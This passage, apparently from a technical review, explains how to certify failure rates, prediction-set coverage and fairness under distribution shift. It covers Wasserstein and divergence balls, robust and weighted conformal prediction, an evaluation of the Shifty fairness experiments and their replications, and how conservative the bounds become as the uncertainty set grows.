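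For a yes-or-no failure, the alternation is unnecessary because F rises with the failure rate p for every positive c. The developer can replace p with its upper confidence bound, u. If p is at most u, F(u, c) is valid for every c at once, so the developer can choose c after seeing the data. For the first assistant, c = 2 gives a bound of 11.0%, and c = 3 gives the 9.6% found earlier. The Wasserstein bound in the previous section required choosing λ in advance because its confidence bound applied to a quantity that depended on λ.

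The same shortcut works for outcomes with several possible values if the only constraint on p is on its mean. Because e^(cv) is convex in v, the worst distribution for every c has mean u and puts all its probability on the smallest and largest values. Giguere's algorithm would find this distribution in its first maximising step if it carried out that step exactly, and every later value would be valid. Giguere noticed that the gradient with respect to p always points in the same direction, and suggested linear programming as a possibly faster method.

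The printed pseudocode for the minimising step, presumably by mistake, adds a multiple of the bound itself to c. Gradient descent would instead subtract a multiple of the bound's slope. Following the pseudocode literally would keep increasing c and push the bound on a failure rate towards 100%. With u in place of p, the result would still be safe despite this error, but it would be useless.

### Sampling scenarios

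When the uncertainty set has too many corners to check and no convenient dual, a developer can draw mixes from it at random and report the highest bound among them. This is a simple form of the *scenario approach*. The probability that N independent draws all miss the 1% of mixes with the highest bounds is 0.99^N, which falls below 5% at N = 299. With 299 draws, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that at most 1% of the set has a higher bound than the reported one. The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of groups.

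This guarantee covers only most of the set, and "most" depends on how the developer draws the mixes. The true deployment mix is not one of these random draws, and it could be among the uncovered 1%. The uncovered part can also be much worse than the rest. Suppose there are fifty groups, only one of them dangerous, and 30 points of the total can go to any group, as in the Shifty experiments. At the worst corner, the dangerous group gets all 30. If the developer divides the 30 points uniformly at random, the probability that this group gets more than a fraction x of them is (1 − x)^49. In half of all searches with 299 draws, no draw gives the dangerous group more than about 3.5 points. The 99% statement is still correct, because mixes close to the corner make up a tiny part of the set.

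Sampling is more informative when the draws vary the way deployment does, for example when they come from a tested model of how the mix changes from month to month. The result then describes what will probably happen under that model. But this requires probabilities for the possible mixes, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid.

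## How can prediction sets keep their coverage under every allowed shift?

The calculations so far find the worst failure rate of a fixed system. If that rate is above the tolerance, the developer has to improve the system or give up the guarantee. The developer has another option if the system can return a set of answers instead of one. A diagnostic tool, for example, could list every plausible diagnosis and fail only if the true one was missing. Longer lists fail less often, so the developer can make them long enough to meet the tolerance under every distribution in U.

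### A threshold from held-out cases

The standard method for building prediction sets is *conformal prediction*. Its simplest version starts with a trained model and a *score* that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The developer computes the score of the true answer for each of n calibration cases held out from training, and uses these scores to choose a threshold. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer with a score at or below the threshold. *Coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true answer.

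Suppose the developer has 999 calibration patients and wants 95% coverage. The threshold is then the 950th smallest score. If a new patient comes from the same distribution, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 950 with probability 95%. This holds for any model, although a bad model will produce long lists. The argument requires only that the 1,000 cases be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A shift between calibration and deployment breaks this assumption.

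The 95% is an average over patients, so coverage could be 99% for younger patients and much lower for older ones. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Guaranteeing it for a few known groups is easier, because the developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each. Coverage then stays at 95% even if the proportions of the groups change.

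### On average, or for the sample in hand

The 95% is also an average over calibration samples. The true coverage for any one sample may be higher or lower, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that it follows a Beta distribution when the scores are continuous. With 999 patients, this distribution has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About 48% of samples give a threshold with less than 95% coverage.

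Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with an image classifier in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They drew 1,000 calibration images from the ImageNet collection, aimed for 90% coverage, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration samples reached 90%.

A slightly higher threshold gives the same kind of guarantee as an upper confidence bound. The jth smallest calibration score gives at least 95% coverage if fewer than j scores lie below the true 95% point of the score distribution. The number of scores below that point has a binomial distribution, so the developer can calculate the smallest j that is large enough in 95% of samples. For 999 patients, j is 961 instead of 950. In the ImageNet experiment, this exact correction raised the share of samples that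 reached 90% coverage to 90.4%, against a target of 90%. The average set grew only from 1.8 to 2.0 of the 1,000 possible labels.

The stronger guarantee needs at least 59 calibration cases for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. For 99% coverage with the same confidence it needs 299, as in the scenario approach, which uses the same calculation. A developer who calibrates once and then uses the threshold for years should prefer the stronger guarantee, because the average one allows coverage to fall short on some calibration samples if it is higher on others, and this developer will have only one sample.

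### Controlling other losses

A list can also be partly wrong. If it omits one of a patient's four conditions, the developer may want to count a loss of one quarter. *Risk control* keeps the average of such a loss below a tolerance. *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Iutzeler and Mazoyer, 2025) describes the version that Bates and colleagues published in 2021. The developer computes an upper confidence bound on the average loss at every threshold, then chooses the lowest threshold such that the bounds at that threshold and all higher ones are within the tolerance.

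This procedure compares many thresholds on the same data, but it needs no correction for multiple testing because the true average loss can only fall as the lists get longer. If the loss falls continuously, the chosen threshold can be too low only if the bound fails at one fixed threshold, where the true loss equals the tolerance. *Conformal risk control*, a related method, keeps the loss within the tolerance only on average over calibration samples.

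### Adding a margin for the shift

If the deployment distribution Q is within total variation distance r of the test distribution P, the probability of any event differs by at most r between them. Once the threshold is fixed, "the list contains the true diagnosis" is such an event, so coverage falls by at most r. When r is 0.02, a 95% set still has at least 93% coverage in deployment. To guarantee 95%, the developer calibrates at 97%, using the 970th of the 999 scores, or the 979th for the high-probability guarantee.

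The inequality applies to every Q in the ball at once, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks Q after seeing the calibration data. It also holds when up to 2% of cases are entirely new. But if r is 0.05 or more, the margin uses up the whole tolerance. The developer would then have to calibrate at 100%, and only a list of every possible diagnosis is certain to be enough.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extend this to other divergence balls. A missed answer is a kind of failure, so the earlier formulas apply, with m, the probability of a miss under P, in place of the failure rate p. For a chi-square ball of radius r, the worst miss rate is

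m + √(r m(1 − m)).

The developer sets this equal to 5%, solves for m, and calibrates at 1 − m. (The formula printed in *Robust Validation* has 2r instead of r, which fits a chi-square divergence defined with a factor of one half.) The required level depends only on the ball and the target, so it is the same for every model and dataset. A guarantee on average coverage still holds after the adjustment. Worst-case coverage is a convex function of coverage under P, so its average over calibration samples is at least its value at the average coverage.

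The table applies this to the cap of 1.2 on the density ratio and to the balls that contain every distribution within that cap. The last column gives the smallest calibration sample that allows a finite threshold under the average guarantee.

| Set | Radius | Calibration level for 95% coverage | Fewest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | – | 95% | 19 |
| Cap of 1.2 | – | 95.8% | 23 |
| Chi-square ball | 0.2 | 99.1% | 115 |
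| KL ball | log 1.2 | 99.95% | 2,012 |
| Total variation ball | 1/6 | None suffices | – |

Replacing a cap with a ball loosens the worst-case bound as much here as it did for failure rates, because missing the true answer is also a rare event.

If the true shift is larger than the developer assumed, the guarantee weakens gradually. A threshold calibrated at 99.1% for a chi-square radius of 0.2 still gives at least 93.3% coverage if the true divergence is 0.4.

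Cauchois and colleagues first tested ordinary conformal intervals on nine regression datasets. In each of 50 repetitions, they split each dataset into equal parts for training, calibration and testing, and reweighted the test part along the direction in which its inputs varied most. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% often covered less than that, even under small shifts. Robust intervals with a radius of 0.01 brought average coverage above 95% on five datasets where ordinary intervals had failed, even though all five had shifted by more than 0.01, and one by 3.65. This can happen because robust intervals guard against the most harmful shift of a given size, and an actual shift may be much less harmful.

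Cauchois and colleagues then used new test sets for three well-known image collections. The makers of these test sets had tried to reproduce the original procedures. Ordinary prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. To choose a radius, Cauchois and colleagues looked for large parts of the original data where coverage was poor and made the radius big enough to maintain coverage there. The robust prediction sets had higher coverage and were not much larger. The procedure doesn't ensure that the new images lie within the chosen radius, so these results support the method as a practical tool but don't verify its assumption.

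### When the scores themselves move

The chi-square and KL balls exclude new cases, and total variation treats a slightly blurred image as an entirely new one. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, separate small changes from large ones. Their set allows every score to move by up to a, and a share r of cases to change arbitrarily. The worst-case coverage of a threshold t is then

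(share of scores under P that are at most t − a) − r.

To guarantee 95% coverage with r = 0.02, the developer takes the 97% point of the score distribution and adds a, the most that scores can move. If that point is 0.80 and a is 0.05, the threshold is 0.85. With a finite calibration sample, the level has to be slightly higher than 97%. Setting a to zero gives the total variation rule, and setting r to zero gives a Wasserstein ball that limits how far any single case moves, like the limit on wind for each drone landing.

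The developer usually knows more about changes in the inputs than about changes in the scores. If an input moves by at most d and the score has Lipschitz constant K, the score moves by at most Kd. Aolaritei and colleagues found this bound too loose for image classifiers, so they used K = 2, a small value that worked in their tests. Coverage stayed above its 90% target when they added noise to the images and changed up to 5% of the labels, but it is not guaranteed because they assumed the value of K.

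The method's best settings reached 90% coverage on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, with about 7 of the 182 possible labels in each set. These settings were found by measuring coverage on the new photographs, which a developer could not do before deployment.

Their guarantee holds on average over calibration samples. Long and colleagues derive a high-probability version by raising the calibration level further, and compare the two on slightly motion-blurred ImageNet images. The average version had a mean coverage of 90.7%, but only 74.5% of calibration samples produced sets that reached the 90% target. With the high-probability version, all 200 samples did, and the median set size rose from 2.5 labels to 6.8. They had tuned the allowed shift to mild corruption, and the guarantee failed more often as the corruption got worse. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same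 type of set for safe planning.

Other work limits the average movement instead. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance between score distributions, and trains the model to make that distance small. This reduced the gap between intended and actual coverage to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. The method suits users who can tolerate the remaining gap, but not those who must guarantee 95% coverage. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) derives similar bounds for coverage at each input.

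### Risk control from a Wasserstein ball

Iutzeler and Mazoyer base risk control directly on distributionally robust optimisation, replacing the usual upper confidence bound with the worst average loss over a Wasserstein ball centred on the calibration sample. The ball's radius must cover both the sampling error and the shift. If the sample is within distance c of the calibration distribution P with 95% probability, and the deployment distribution Q is within distance s of P, a ball of radius c + s contains Q with at least 95% probability.

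The ball doesn't depend on the model or the threshold, so the bound holds for every model and threshold. The developer can therefore train the model and set the threshold on the same data, which ordinary split methods do not allow. However, the formula for c contains unknown constants, and in high dimensions more data hardly shrink the ball, as with other balls centred on a sample. In their experiments, Iutzeler and Mazoyer set c proportional to 1/√n as a rule of thumb, so the proof doesn't cover those results.

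One experiment calibrated prediction intervals on 250 simulated cases, aiming for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The inputs were then shifted by a Wasserstein distance of 0.612. The rule of thumb gave c = 0.894, and adding this to the shift gave a minimum radius of 1.506. A radius of 0.5 was too small even without the shift, 1.0 was enough only without the shift, and 2.0 gave satisfactory coverage with it. The ordinary Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds also held up under the shift, but only because they were already very pessimistic.

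### Weighting by a density ratio

A developer who knows how the inputs will change doesn't need to guard against the worst case. *Weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019 for covariate shift, weights each calibration score by its density ratio. The threshold is the point at or below which the calibration scores carry 95% of the total weight, counting the new case's weight in the total.

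Suppose 20% of calibration patients have not had a scan, and the developer knows that this will rise to 40% in deployment. At a certain threshold, the tool's list misses the true diagnosis for 8% of patients without a scan and 3% of those with one. The overall miss rate is then 4% in the calibration data and 5% in deployment (0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3%). Weighting the calibration data gives this threshold, which is equivalent to calibrating for 96% coverage without weights. A developer who knew only that no event would become more than twice as likely would have to calibrate for 97.5% coverage and accept longer lists.

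The advantage depends on the weights being right. If 60% of patients turn out not to have had a scan, the miss rate is 6% and the guarantee is false. A cap of 3 would have covered this change, but it requires calibrating at 98.3%. With four groups the ratio is easy to state, but for images or text someone has to estimate it, and Cauchois and colleagues think this is likely impossible in high dimensions.

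Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, apply the weights to calibration losses to get a high-probability guarantee. They compare this with rejection sampling, which discards calibration cases at random until the rest resemble deployment. Weighting gave fewer false negatives in a synthetic fraud-detection task and smaller prediction sets in image classification.

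A developer can also combine the two approaches. If the weights describe a distribution within total variation distance r of the true Q, coverage falls short by at most r. A developer who trusts that r is at most 0.01 can therefore calibrate the weighted method at 96% to get at least 95% coverage. The uncertainty set then has to cover only the error in the weights, which may be much smaller than the whole shift.

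## Do the guarantees hold in experiments?

Shifty, the method that reweights test results to allow for demographic shift, should return an unfair model in at most 5% of runs. Estimating that rate requires many training samples from the same distribution, each followed by the same kind of shift. Real data rarely come like that, so the experiments simulate both the samples and the shifts.

### Simulating a shift

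Giguere, first in a dissertation and later with colleagues, treats a real data set as if it were the whole population. Each trial has four steps.

1. Draw a training sample from the population at random, with replacement.
2. Run each algorithm on the sample to get a model or, if the algorithm allows it, "No Solution Found".
3. Choose a deployment mix from the uncertainty set. In the harder tests, this is the mix at which the trained model is least fair.
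4. Compute the model's fairness and accuracy under the original mix and under the deployment mix.

The last step has no sampling error because the experimenters know the whole population. A trial counts as a violation only if the algorithm returns a model that breaks the fairness limit.

The paper uses two data sets, and the dissertation's shift experiments use only the Brazilian one.

| | Adult census data | Brazilian university data |
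|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842, from the 1994 US census | 43,303 students |
| Prediction | Income above $50,000 a year | Grade point average above 3.0 out of 4.0 |
| Fairness between | Black and white people | Women and men |
| Groups whose shares shift | Two sexes | Five races |
| Largest group's share (allowed range) | 67.6% (33.8–83.8%) | 87.1% (61.0–90.9%) |
| Smallest group's share (allowed range) | 32.4% (16.2–66.1%) | 0.2% (0.2–30.1%) |

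The census experiments leave out people of other races. On both data sets, the algorithms had to satisfy one of five fairness definitions at a time. A positive prediction means a high income or a high grade average. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Definition | What it limits | Census | Students (paper) | Students (dissertation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Gap in rates of positive predictions | 5 | 10 | 10 |
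| Disparate impact | Lower rate of positive predictions divided by the higher | At least 0.8 | At least 0.8 | At least 0.8 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap in false-positive rates | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Predictive equality | Gap in false-negative rates | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Equalized odds | Sum of the two error-rate gaps | 20 | 10 | 10 |

(Many authors use the names "equal opportunity" and "predictive equality" the other way round.)

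### Violations before and after the shift

The paper compares Shifty's t version with four existing methods. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms guarantee fairness only on the training distribution, and according to the paper, so does Fairlearn. Fairness Constraints offers no guarantee. RFLearn is designed to keep models fair under covariate shift, but it also offers no guarantee.

In one set of experiments, Shifty was given the deployment mix. In the student data, one race grew from 0.6% to 30% of the population while the largest shrank from 87.1% to 60%. Shifty's violation rate after the shift never exceeded 5% for any fairness definition on either data set. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn often returned unfair models, with some exceptions. For example, Fairlearn was consistently fair under the equal opportunity limit on the census data, and both it and RFLearn often came close to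 the 5% threshold on the student data. Giguere and colleagues report that Shifty's models also stayed fair when it was given only ranges for the mix, while those of earlier algorithms were sometimes unfair.

Some of these comparisons are unfair to the other methods. Fairlearn was not designed to prevent disparate impact, and Fairness Constraints targets neither disparate impact nor demographic parity as the paper defines them. Their violations under those definitions don't show that they fail at what they were designed to do.

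Shifty usually returned a model when it was given the deployment mix. The exceptions were the tests on student data with limits on equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. In those tests it mostly returned no model, while every other method returned unfair models more than 5% of the time.

The dissertation's tests are harder because they search for the worst allowed mix separately for each trained model. They compare ordinary Seldonian algorithms with robust ones, each in a t version and a Hoeffding version. All of them train linear models on the students' nine entrance exam scores. The guarantees of the ordinary algorithms held on the original population. But at the worst allowed mix, the ordinary algorithms' models were unfair more than 5% of the time under all five definitions, while the robust algorithms' models were consistently fair.

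These results are good evidence that ordinary guarantees break under an adversarial shift, but weaker evidence that the robust algorithms' violation rate is below 5%. Giguere ran 25 trials for each setting. Even with no violations in 25 trials, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 11%, and getting it below 5% would take 59 trials without a violation. Several definitions and sample sizes gave the same result, which strengthens the case, though trials that returned no model also count as safe. The numerical search may also have missed the worst mix, so the true worst-case rates could be higher than the measured ones for both the ordinary and robust algorithms.

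The Hoeffding version was safe in these tests only because it never returned a model. Its margin of error is proportional to the largest weight, which is about 150 for the smallest race. For a rate measured on 100,000 students, the margin at 95% confidence is

150 × √( ln 20 / 200,000 ) ≈ 0.58,

or 58 percentage points, when the gap has to stay below 10. The t version's margin depends on how much the weighted outcomes actually vary, and it did return models consistently once the training samples were large enough. For demographic parity, it needed about as much data as the ordinary algorithms. For the other definitions it needed more.

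### How much accuracy the models lost

Robust models may be less accurate because the stricter requirement rules out every highly accurate model, or because the algorithm fails to find or certify an accurate model that meets it. Giguere tried to separate these explanations by using full knowledge of the population to estimate the best accuracy that any linear model could achieve under each requirement. Random search did worse than the Seldonian algorithms, so Giguere obtained the estimates by taking a model that one of those algorithms had found and improving it with CMA-ES, an optimiser that repeatedly varies the best solutions so far.

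In most of the experiments, requiring fairness under every allowed mix, rather than only on the original population, lowered the best accuracy found by about five percentage points. This figure is rough because the optimiser may have missed better models under either requirement. The robust algorithms lost more than five points in total because they fell well short of their best possible accuracy, while the ordinary algorithms came close to theirs.

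Giguere attributes the shortfall to the best robust models being too close to the limit to certify. Under predictive equality, the most accurate model that was fair on the original population had g ≈ −0.0126, where g is the gap minus the permitted ten points. An algorithm can return this model if its upper confidence bound overestimates g by no more than 1.26 percentage points. The most accurate model that was fair under every allowed mix had g ≈ −0.0021, which allows an error of only 0.21 points. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a margin one sixth as large requires about 36 times as much data. Reweighting makes the outcomes more variable, which requires still more data.

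But more data might not be enough. Shifty bounds each rate in a fairness gap separately, which can make the bound on the gap much too high, as explained earlier. This excess remains at any sample size, and with a margin of 0.21 points, even a small excess would make the model fail.

The paper gives a much more favorable account of accuracy than the dissertation. It states that, with enough data, Shifty's models are no less accurate in the test domain than models without a fairness guarantee. Its appendix makes a weaker claim, reporting "very little loss" on the census data when the mix was known. For the student data, it reports comparable results except under the three strict limits that usually produced no solution.

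The two accounts do not directly contradict each other, because their settings differ. The paper's claim compares Shifty with other training methods, which may be less accurate than they could be. The dissertation compares the robust algorithms with ordinary Seldonian ones and with the best linear model that Giguere could find, both before and after the shift. The census data are also a far easier case. With two groups, neither of them small, the largest possible weight is about 2 instead of 150, so guarding against the shift reduces precision only a little. For equal opportunity and predictive equality, the paper's limit on the gap in the student data is also half the dissertation's. The claim of no loss of accuracy therefore holds at most for certain data sets and limits.

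### Limiting the density ratio instead of the groups

The dissertation's other robust algorithm needs no list of groups. Giguere tested it on the same students without using their race, under demographic parity, disparate impact and equal opportunity. For each trained model, he used an optimiser to find the deployment distribution that made the model least fair, with no student more than 1.2 times as likely to appear as in the original population. As before, ordinary Seldonian models were fair on the original population but often unfair after the shift, while the robust models stayed fair.

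In all but one of the experiments, requiring fairness under the shift hardly lowered the best achievable accuracy, but the robust algorithms never came close to it. Giguere again blames limited data and expects larger samples to solve the problem.

The cause may instead be the conversion from a cap to a KL ball. The algorithm guards against every distribution within a KL divergence of log 1.2, a far larger set than the cap allows. Suppose a model makes positive predictions for the same share of women and men, and the developer knows this share exactly. If the algorithm applies the KL limit within each sex and bounds the two rates separately, the model passes the ten-point demographic parity test only if the share is below about 0.7% or above about 99.3%. If the algorithm applied the cap directly in the same way, the model would pass with any share up to 8.3% or from 91.7% upward. With the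 KL limit, the algorithm can certify only models that give almost everyone the same prediction, however much data it has.

This also makes the safety result less impressive. Under a cap of 1.2, a rate below 0.7% can hardly change, so models that passed such a strict test were unlikely to become unfair in the simulated deployment. The experiment confirms that the guarantee is valid there, but the test is strict because it protects against shifts that the experiment never produced.

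### Two attempts at replication

Two studies of Shifty, published in July 2023 in *ReScience C*, a journal for replications of computational research, both found that its fairness guarantee held. Although they agree on this main point, the journal marks *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, 2023) as a replication and *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"* (Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues, 2023) as a failure to replicate, shown by the "¬" ("not") in its title.

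Buchner and colleagues ran the original code with small adjustments, using the same data sets and fairness definitions. This took 80 hours of computing. Their results were close to the published ones and supported the guarantee for both known and unknown mixes, but they could not verify that Shifty loses no accuracy. Shifty and the methods it competes with use different classifiers and optimisers, so a difference in accuracy may not be due to the guarantee. The original paper presents its results only as graphs, which made exact comparison difficult, so Buchner and colleagues published their raw numbers.

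They also questioned whether Shifty works with any type of model. It does in theory, because the safety test uses only the model's predictions. The published code, however, trains every model with CMA-ES, a method that doesn't need gradients but takes more time, computing power and data than the usual ways of training neural networks.

Some settings in the code also differed from those in the paper, and the paper itself is inconsistent in places. Its text implies that the allowed ranges for the census data are 25 points wide, but the ranges in its table are about 50 points wide. The formula for choosing a candidate uses the lowest error rate over the allowed mixes, although the text describes it as the worst case. The safety test can still give a valid guarantee for whatever set it is given, but anyone reproducing the accuracy figures has to guess which settings produced them.

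Agafonov and colleagues added a diabetes data set and a different classifier, a small neural network, to the original experiments. Shifty never returned an unfair model in either the original or the additional experiments. Its accuracy was about 3% lower than that of the other fairness methods. They counted this as support for the accuracy claim, which they had stated as a "minor loss of accuracy", but the original paper claimed no loss, and the 3% drop counts against that. They could not reproduce the claim that Shifty stops returning "No Solution Found" as the training sample grows, because they found too little evidence for it.

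The missing evidence about how often the method returns a model also matters for the safety result, because a method that returns models less often has fewer chances to return an unfair one. Together, the replications give good support to the guarantee, but they don't establish how often a developer could expect to get a model or how accurate it would be.

### Testing the mathematics and testing the assumption

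In every Shifty experiment, the deployment mix came from the assumed set. The simulation chooses new racial shares within the allowed ranges, picks a race according to those shares, and then picks a random student of that race from the original population. This satisfies both of the method's assumptions exactly, because the mix is in the set and nothing within a group changes.

Giguere designed the experiments so that the assumptions about the deployment distribution held. If models turned out unfair more often than promised, the cause therefore had to be the bound or its implementation. This test is useful because the method could fail even when its assumptions hold. The t bound is only approximate, the search for the supremum can stop too low, and the code may contain errors.

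The same design prevents the experiments from revealing a wrong assumption. Suppose a model makes positive predictions for 50% of women and 45% of men in every race. The gap is then five points whatever racial mix the simulation uses. If the university later introduces an entrance exam on which men score higher, the model might make positive predictions for 65% of men, and the gap would be 15 points. The guarantee would fail in use, although a million simulated trials would have shown no violation.

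The baselines' results need similar caution because an optimiser chose the worst mix for each model. The frequent violations among ordinary Seldonian models show that an unfavourable shift can make them unfair, but not how often this happens in practice.

Census data from different years differ in ways that no experimenter designed. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* derives limits on how much a predictor's unfairness can grow when the distribution within each group changes by a bounded amount, whatever the cause. It compares such limits with the 2014 and 2018 income data described earlier, which include California, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. The comparison suggests that the limits can be useful even when the assumptions that simplify their calculation hold only approximately.

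This is a harder test than a simulation, because a real population may not change in the way the theory assumes. But checking the limits requires data from 2018 to measure how far each distribution moved. The comparison can therefore show whether a limit holds for a shift of the measured size, but not whether a developer in 2014 would have allowed for a shift that large. The five states also went through the same four years of national economic change, so they are not independent examples of population shift.

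## What does the guarantee cost as the set grows?

A developer in 2014 who doubted the assumed set could have chosen a larger one. A larger set is more likely to contain the deployment distribution, but it can only raise the worst-case bound. If every distribution in U also belongs to U′, then

sup B(q) over U ≤ sup B(q) over U′.

How much the bound rises depends on which distributions the developer adds to the set. The assistant's bound is 1.32% if between 5% and 30% of requests are unusual. Including shares below 5% does not raise the bound, because the assistant does better when fewer requests are unusual. Including shares up to 40% raises it to 1.68%, above the tolerance of 1.5%.

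### Sources of conservatism

*Conservatism* is the amount by which a worst-case bound exceeds the actual safety quantity. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, note that the literature has no agreed definition and that some authors equate conservatism with the size of the set. But a larger set does not always make the bound more conservative, since adding the shares below 5% enlarges the set without changing the bound.

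If 12% of requests turn out to be unusual and the observed failure rates are the true ones, the assistant fails on 0.54% of requests, 0.78 percentage points below the bound of 1.32%. Of this gap, 0.50 points arise because the share of unusual requests is 12% rather than the worst allowed share of 30%, and more testing cannot reduce this part. The other 0.28 points are the margin for sampling error.

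Part of this margin comes from reweighting, which makes some test cases count much more than others. The *effective sample size* measures the resulting loss of precision. If w is the weight of each test case, it is

(Σ w)² / Σ w², with both sums over all n cases.

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single case has all the weight. As *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains, in large samples it is about n / (1 + chi-square), where chi-square is the chi-square divergence. At a 30% share the divergence is 0.44, so the 10,000 tests have an effective size of about 6,900. In the Brazilian student data, at the corner that gives the smallest racial group the most weight, 10,000 students have an effective size of only about 220.

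Even these figures can be too optimistic. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) assumes that the size of the errors is unrelated to the weights, but the assistant's unusual requests have both the largest weights and most of the failures. At a 30% share, its margin is therefore the same as that from about 3,700 unweighted tests with the same failure rate, not 6,900. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) also warns that the effective sample size cannot fully describe accuracy for a particular quantity. This number is best used as a warning sign, with the pass decision based on the bound itself.

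Reweighting for a large shift can require a very large number of samples. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that accurate reweighting takes roughly e^KL samples when the logarithm of the density ratio does not fluctuate much. If a hundred independent features each shift by a KL divergence of 0.1, the total divergence is 10 and reweighting takes about 22,000 samples. With two hundred such features, it takes nearly 500 million.

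A set can also be wider than the belief it represents. For example, converting a density-ratio cap into a KL ball raised a bound from 1.2% to 11.5%. A related problem, which Tsang and Shehadeh describe, is that under many common sets the worst distribution puts all its probability on a few points. In Scarf's newsvendor problem, the worst demand distribution has only two possible values, although real demand usually has many. Restricting the set to a plausible family of distributions removes such cases, but someone then has to justify the choice of family.

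Adding up separate worst cases can also combine conditions that never occur together. In one case, calculating the gap between men and women from separate intervals gave three points instead of one. Bounding the combined quantity directly, where possible, avoids this overestimate.

### How fast the bound rises

The worst failure rate rises linearly with a density-ratio cap or a total variation radius. Under a chi-square ball, the increase is proportional to the square root of the radius. When failures start at 1%, a radius of 0.01 adds about one percentage point and a radius of 0.04 adds about two. The rise is steepest at very small radii, and halving the radius removes less than a third of the increase. KL balls behave similarly when the radius is small.

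For a Wasserstein ball, the bound also grows linearly with the radius when the loss has a Lipschitz constant. Gokavarapu and colleagues note that if nothing limits the system's sensitivity, an arbitrarily small shift can raise the risk from 0 to 1.

The number of certified cases can drop sharply as the set grows. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested an image classifier on 100 images that it had labelled correctly, allowing each image to be sheared by up to a given amount. The verifier certified 76 images when the limit was 0.1 and only 4 when it was 0.2. The verifier stopped after 20 minutes per image, so some of the uncertified images may also have been robust.

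### Reporting the whole curve

A single bound doesn't show any of this, so a developer could report the bound for every size of set. The table below does this for the assistant, where each set contains shares from 5% to the value in the first column.

| Largest share of unusual requests | Failure rate at that share | Student's t bound | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as tested) | 0.48% | 0.59% | 10,000 |
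| 20% | 0.76% | 0.95% | 9,000 |
| 30% | 1.04% | 1.32% | 6,900 |
| 35% | 1.18% | 1.50% | 5,900 |
| 40% | 1.32% | 1.68% | 5,000 |
| 46% | 1.49% | 1.90% | 4,100 |

The *breakdown size* is the largest set for which the system still meets its tolerance. If the observed rates are exact, the assistant's failure rate, 0.2% + 2.8% × s, reaches the 1.5% tolerance at a share s of 46.4%. The t bound reaches 1.5% at a share of 35.0%, so between these two shares the assistant meets the tolerance but the developer cannot certify that it does.

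More tests narrow the gap, especially tests of unusual requests. If the failure rates stay the same, another 9,000 requests from the test distribution move the certified share from 35% to about 38%. The same number of tests spent entirely on unusual requests moves it to about 42%. (The weights then have to use the new test shares.)

The gap can't be closed completely, and closing the last few points takes far more tests. With the original mix of tests, certifying a 40% share would take about 41,000 tests, 45% about a million, and 46% about 12 million. Even then, the assistant would pass only about half the time, because the bound would be centred on the tolerance. Priye and colleagues found a similar pattern when certifying many groups at once. With a true error rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, going from 1 group to 500 raised the examples needed per group only from 179 to 600, far less than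 the increase when the error rate approached the limit. Enlarging a set requires more tests mainly because it brings the worst true rate closer to the tolerance.

Publishing the whole curve doesn't require a stricter confidence level. The earlier proof relied only on the bound being valid at the true deployment mix q*. When it is, the worst-case bound is valid for every set that contains q*. Readers who disagree about the plausible range can therefore each use the part of the curve that matches their own range, provided that q* does not depend on the test results.

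The developer can also calculate the certified breakdown size from the same data. It exceeds the true breakdown size only if the bound is within the tolerance at some share just above 46.4%, where the true failure rate exceeds the tolerance. If the t approximation holds, this happens in at most 5% of tests.

### Breakdown sizes in the literature

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest distribution shift, measured by KL divergence, at which its average loss reaches a chosen threshold. They argue that engineers can judge a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible radius. They compare this to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which the causal finding was credible because an unmeasured factor would have had to be unrealistically strong to explain it away. In one of their examples,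 two classifiers of healthcare use had almost the same accuracy on 2015 data but diverged sharply in later years.

*The s-value* (2021) applies a similar idea to statistical estimates and can restrict the shift to chosen variables. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also covers new cases. It assigns one penalty to changing a case and another to changing its weight, then finds the combination of changes that raises the risk to the threshold with the smallest total penalty. The result depends on the ratio of the two penalties, which the user has to choose.

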